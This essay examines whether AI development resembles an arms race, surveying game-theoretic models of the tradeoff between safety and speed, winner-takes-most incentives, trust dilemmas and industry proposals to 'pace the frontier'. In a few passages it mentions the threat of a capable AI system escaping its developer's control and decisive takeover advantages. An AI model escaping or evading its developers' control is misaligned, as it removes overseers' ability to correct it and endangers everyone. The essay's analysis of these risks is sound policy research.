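Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. It places no limit on research, so each lab gains as much as before from arriving a month sooner, and the three labs stay at 50 percent. Audits might lead the companies to spend more on safety, but the risk in the model would still be 53.6 percent if every lab spent a quarter of its compute on safety. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still leave each lab free to choose its speed. A voluntary pledge on speed would also fail, because any lab that kept to the coordinated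 pace would gain by breaking the pledge.

This conclusion follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that audits can affect safety but not speed. A real auditor who found a dangerous flaw might persuade a board to delay a release, which would slow at least one lab. Gan acknowledges that the model cannot measure how well auditing and oversight work. Evidence on that may come soon, because in early December the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

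## Where the comparison between AI and arms holds and where it fails

The argument that AI developers are in the same position as arming rivals has four premises:

1. Safety uses resources that speed needs.
2. The winner takes most of the prize.
3. Each party would race whatever the others did.
4. Restraint cannot last without someone to enforce it.

If all four premises are true, developers will race even though each would prefer that nobody did. But the evidence for each premise is different, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

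### Safety uses resources that speed needs

A chip testing a model for dangerous behaviour can't train the next model at the same time, so the premise of a tradeoff holds in the short run. How much speed a lab gives up for each gain in safety matters more, and in some cases it could give up none.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled labs that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's odds of avoiding a disaster are

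s = A × X^a × p^(−θ),

where X is the compute it spends on safety, p is the performance of its system, and A and a measure how productive safety research is. The last term, θ, is the "safety tax", which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it improves. If θ is near zero or negative, the tradeoff largely disappears. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it were both capable and safe.

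Suppose doubling the compute for either kind of research raises its output by about 41 percent. If a lab doubles its spending on both, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5, stay the same when θ is 1, and fall by 29 percent when θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper compute also makes a race between identical labs safer when θ is below 1 and more dangerous when it is above 1. They solved the model numerically for many parameter values rather than proving the result, and they did not estimate θ for real systems.

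The car example probably makes the problem look too easy. Customers reward safety they can observe. They can tell whether a chatbot follows instructions, but not whether a much more capable successor would escape its developer's control. So θ may be low for everyday reliability and much higher for the catastrophes that race models are about.

Some of what a lab spends on speed also produces butter, because a more capable model can write software or help a scientist. If two labs improve their models equally, both can earn more and their customers benefit too. Nobody consumes missiles, and neither country gains when two rivals both double their stock.

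Advocates of racing also argue that speed helps safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes two reasons for this view: researchers learn most from the most capable systems, and those systems can do some of the research themselves. The paper rejects the argument, replying that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of systems is available for half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it. This reply is weaker if AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else.

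Nobody outside the labs can say with much confidence how the labs divide their resources between speed and safety. No leading lab appears to publish a regular breakdown of its compute or staff. OpenAI once pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superhuman systems, but it disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that it never kept the pledge. *How much of AI labs research is safety* describes an attempt to estimate safety's share of each company's research by using a language model to sort the titles of its publications. This is a rough proxy because companies differ in what they choose to publish and titles don't show how much compute the work used.

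### The winner takes most of the prize

In the earlier two-lab example, the loser got nothing. Suppose instead that the winner still gets the full prize and the loser gets something worth a fraction w of it, perhaps by copying the winner's methods. Lab 1 then expects

[p₁ + w(1 − p₁)] × (200 − G₁ − G₂)/200,

where p₁ is its share of the total speed. Winning now improves a lab's position by only 1 − w, and a catastrophe costs the loser something too. Both effects favour safety, and each lab puts

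50(1 − w)

units into speed. If the loser's share is worth half the prize, each lab chooses 25 units and the chance of survival rises from 50 to 75 percent. If it is worth four-fifths, each chooses 10 units and the chance of survival is 90 percent. Ten units was the limit that neither lab would keep to when the loser got nothing. (If the loser's share comes out of the winner's prize, speed falls faster still, to 50(1 − 2w)/(1 − w), and it reaches zero when the two split the prize equally.)

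In the formula, w can also be negative, which means a government thinks defeat would be worse than a catastrophe that hit everyone. At w = −0.5, each side puts 75 units into speed and the chance of survival is 25 percent.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that w is large in the contest between the United States and China, because AI has no finish line and knowledge about it leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. Companies also train their models on a rival's outputs. Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese companies that involved more than 16 million exchanges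 with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Some technologies don't leak like this. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, and attribute this to factories, capital and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. This is a bigger problem for their argument than they allow, because AI depends on the chips those machines make. A rival that learns a method immediately may still lack the hardware to use it at the same scale.

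The main counterargument is that AI will speed up AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. A four-month lead matters little at an ordinary pace of progress. But if automated research made progress ten times faster, four months would bring more than three years of advances at the old rate, and the leader might gain overwhelming power before anyone caught up.

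Arbel and Tokson reply that such growth would have to be exponential to produce a lasting lead, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state falling behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and that very fast progress makes it more likely that no human controls the result. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive, but they are also reasons to expect a dangerous contest. A state that steals or sabotages to avoid losing doesn't believe that w is large.

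Governments act on what they believe about w, even if they are wrong. Arbel and Tokson therefore worry that talk of a race could create one, as each country sees the other's investment as a threat. If they are right about leakage, convincing both governments of it would slow the race without a treaty.

### Each party would race whatever the other did

People who call AI an arms race often mean that it is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A shared hazard can change these incentives. Suppose a state values victory at 10, defeat at −20 and catastrophe at −100, compared with a world in which nobody builds the technology. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent whether one state races or both do. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins, and two states that both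 race have equal chances of winning.

If its rival holds back, a state that races can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, which is worse than the zero it gets by holding back too. If its rival races, it can expect about −19 by racing and −32 by holding back. Each state should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and game theorists call this kind of game a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. If the loss from a catastrophe were only 40, a state could expect 2.5 from racing alone, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

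If a second racer adds enough to the danger, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent when one state races and 30 percent when both do. If the rival races, racing too is then worth −33.5, slightly worse than the −32 from holding back. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether a party thinks its own entry makes a catastrophe more likely. The same was true for the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modelled.

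Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma for states. They accept the racers' assumptions that it would give a decisive military advantage and that well-informed states put survival first. On those assumptions, a state that races invites a preventive attack, might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower, and would give whoever runs the project enormous power at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma, then reduce the payoff from mutual racing because of the risks, and the payoff from racing alone because the advantage may not be decisive. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one party in each version.

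| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After reducing both racing payoffs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The middle row is a weaker result than it looks, because racing does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back and better against one that races. A cautious state would therefore still race unless the payoff from racing while the rival holds back fell a little further.

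In the last row, which is Katzke and Futerman's, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But in another of their examples, 80 percent confidence in the rival's restraint isn't enough. If the United States saw a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent risk that China would build one if it didn't, it would build, supposing it considered the two outcomes equally bad. The example leaves out the risk of war and the threat to democracy at home, so the case for a trust dilemma depends heavily on how large those are.

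Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a moratorium would serve each state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The model has four possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe victory.

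- If the cost is low, both states race, especially when they are close to level.
- At higher costs, the game can become a trust dilemma.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.
- If the cost is high enough, both pause without needing to trust each other.

Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, as does a smaller advantage for the winner. Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but think it is growing because more people see loss of control as a serious danger. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which are not a very good guide to what the American and Chinese governments believe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

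So whether the third premise holds depends on what a party believes about AI. It holds for a party that thinks the risk is small or the prize enormous, and fails for one that thinks a catastrophe is both likely enough and bad enough. It could therefore hold for one rival and not the other, even when both face the same technology.

### Restraint cannot last without an enforcer

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In July, employees of AI companies had published an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The letter eventually collected more than 1,300 signatures. In *Cooperating against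 Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government forcing them to.

In this model, two firms each choose a speed, from a complete pause to an all-out race, and can change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and neither firm can speed it up by spending more. The scarce resource is therefore time, not a budget. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does. Whenever the more advanced firm's system is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

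To illustrate the result with made-up figures, suppose that racing raises a firm's annual profit growth by 40 percentage points and lowers its rival's by 20. Suppose also that safety advances at half of top speed, and that the risk of disaster does not depend on how far the leading system is ahead of safety.

- If the risk is below 10 percent a year, the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
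- Between 10 and 20 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 20 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing, which is half the difference between 40 and 20, or 10. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races, which is half of 40, or 20. Between the two cutoffs, each firm would rather that both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

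The formulas imply that if AI progress only took profits from the rival and created nothing new, as with weapons, the lower cutoff would be close to zero, and the firms could sustain pacing at almost any level of risk. Restraint is harder in AI partly because capability is useful, so firms that agree to slow down give up new value as well as an advantage over their rival.

Pacing also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Labs often use new models internally before releasing them, and a firm that races in secret can build a lead before its rival responds. With the discount rate of 25 percent a year and the disaster risk of 11 percent used above, pacing fails if firms can hide their progress for more than about eight months. With a risk of 15 percent, pacing holds even if progress stays hidden for about four years. At a high enough risk, it holds however long progress stays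 hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could help rivals learn of progress sooner.

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about detection between states, because a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide. They note that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed less compute. It is also easier to detect a large data centre than to find out what it is running.

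The model may make restraint look easier than it is, because no firm ever wins outright. A firm that breaks the pace gains profits, but its rival stays in business and can punish it by racing. If a lead could become decisive, the rival might not survive to punish anyone, and the problem would look more like Powell's, in which promises fail when power shifts suddenly. Someone who rejects the fourth premise because of this model therefore has to reject the second as well. A firm that starts with systems far ahead of safety may never slow down, because those systems would continue to create risk during a long wait.

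Experiments offer a little evidence on whether players restrain themselves in response to each other. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play a race game and compared them with 340 human records from an earlier study of the same game. In each round, two players each choose between a safe move, which advances them by 1, and an unsafe move, which advances them by 1.5 and pays more that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything. The chance of that loss rises with the player's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version.

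In the first five rounds, people made the unsafe move 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. An opponent's previous move best predicted what people did next, and they were more likely to play unsafe after an opponent had done so. Pacing requires roughly this behaviour. Only some of the models responded to the opponent in this way, and it isn't clear that they all understood the game. On a comprehension test, a smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent. The experiment also leaves out the shared hazard, because only the winner can lose everything.

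Lab leaders don't seem to expect voluntary restraint to be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Critics see a commercial motive. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

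Even if the critics are right about the motive, the rule could still reduce the risk, since a firm that profits from a slower race has a reason to support slowing it. But we cannot conclude from the pacing model that the public would gain overall, because the model includes only two firms. It leaves out newcomers that a rule could shut out and customers who would have to wait longer for better AI.
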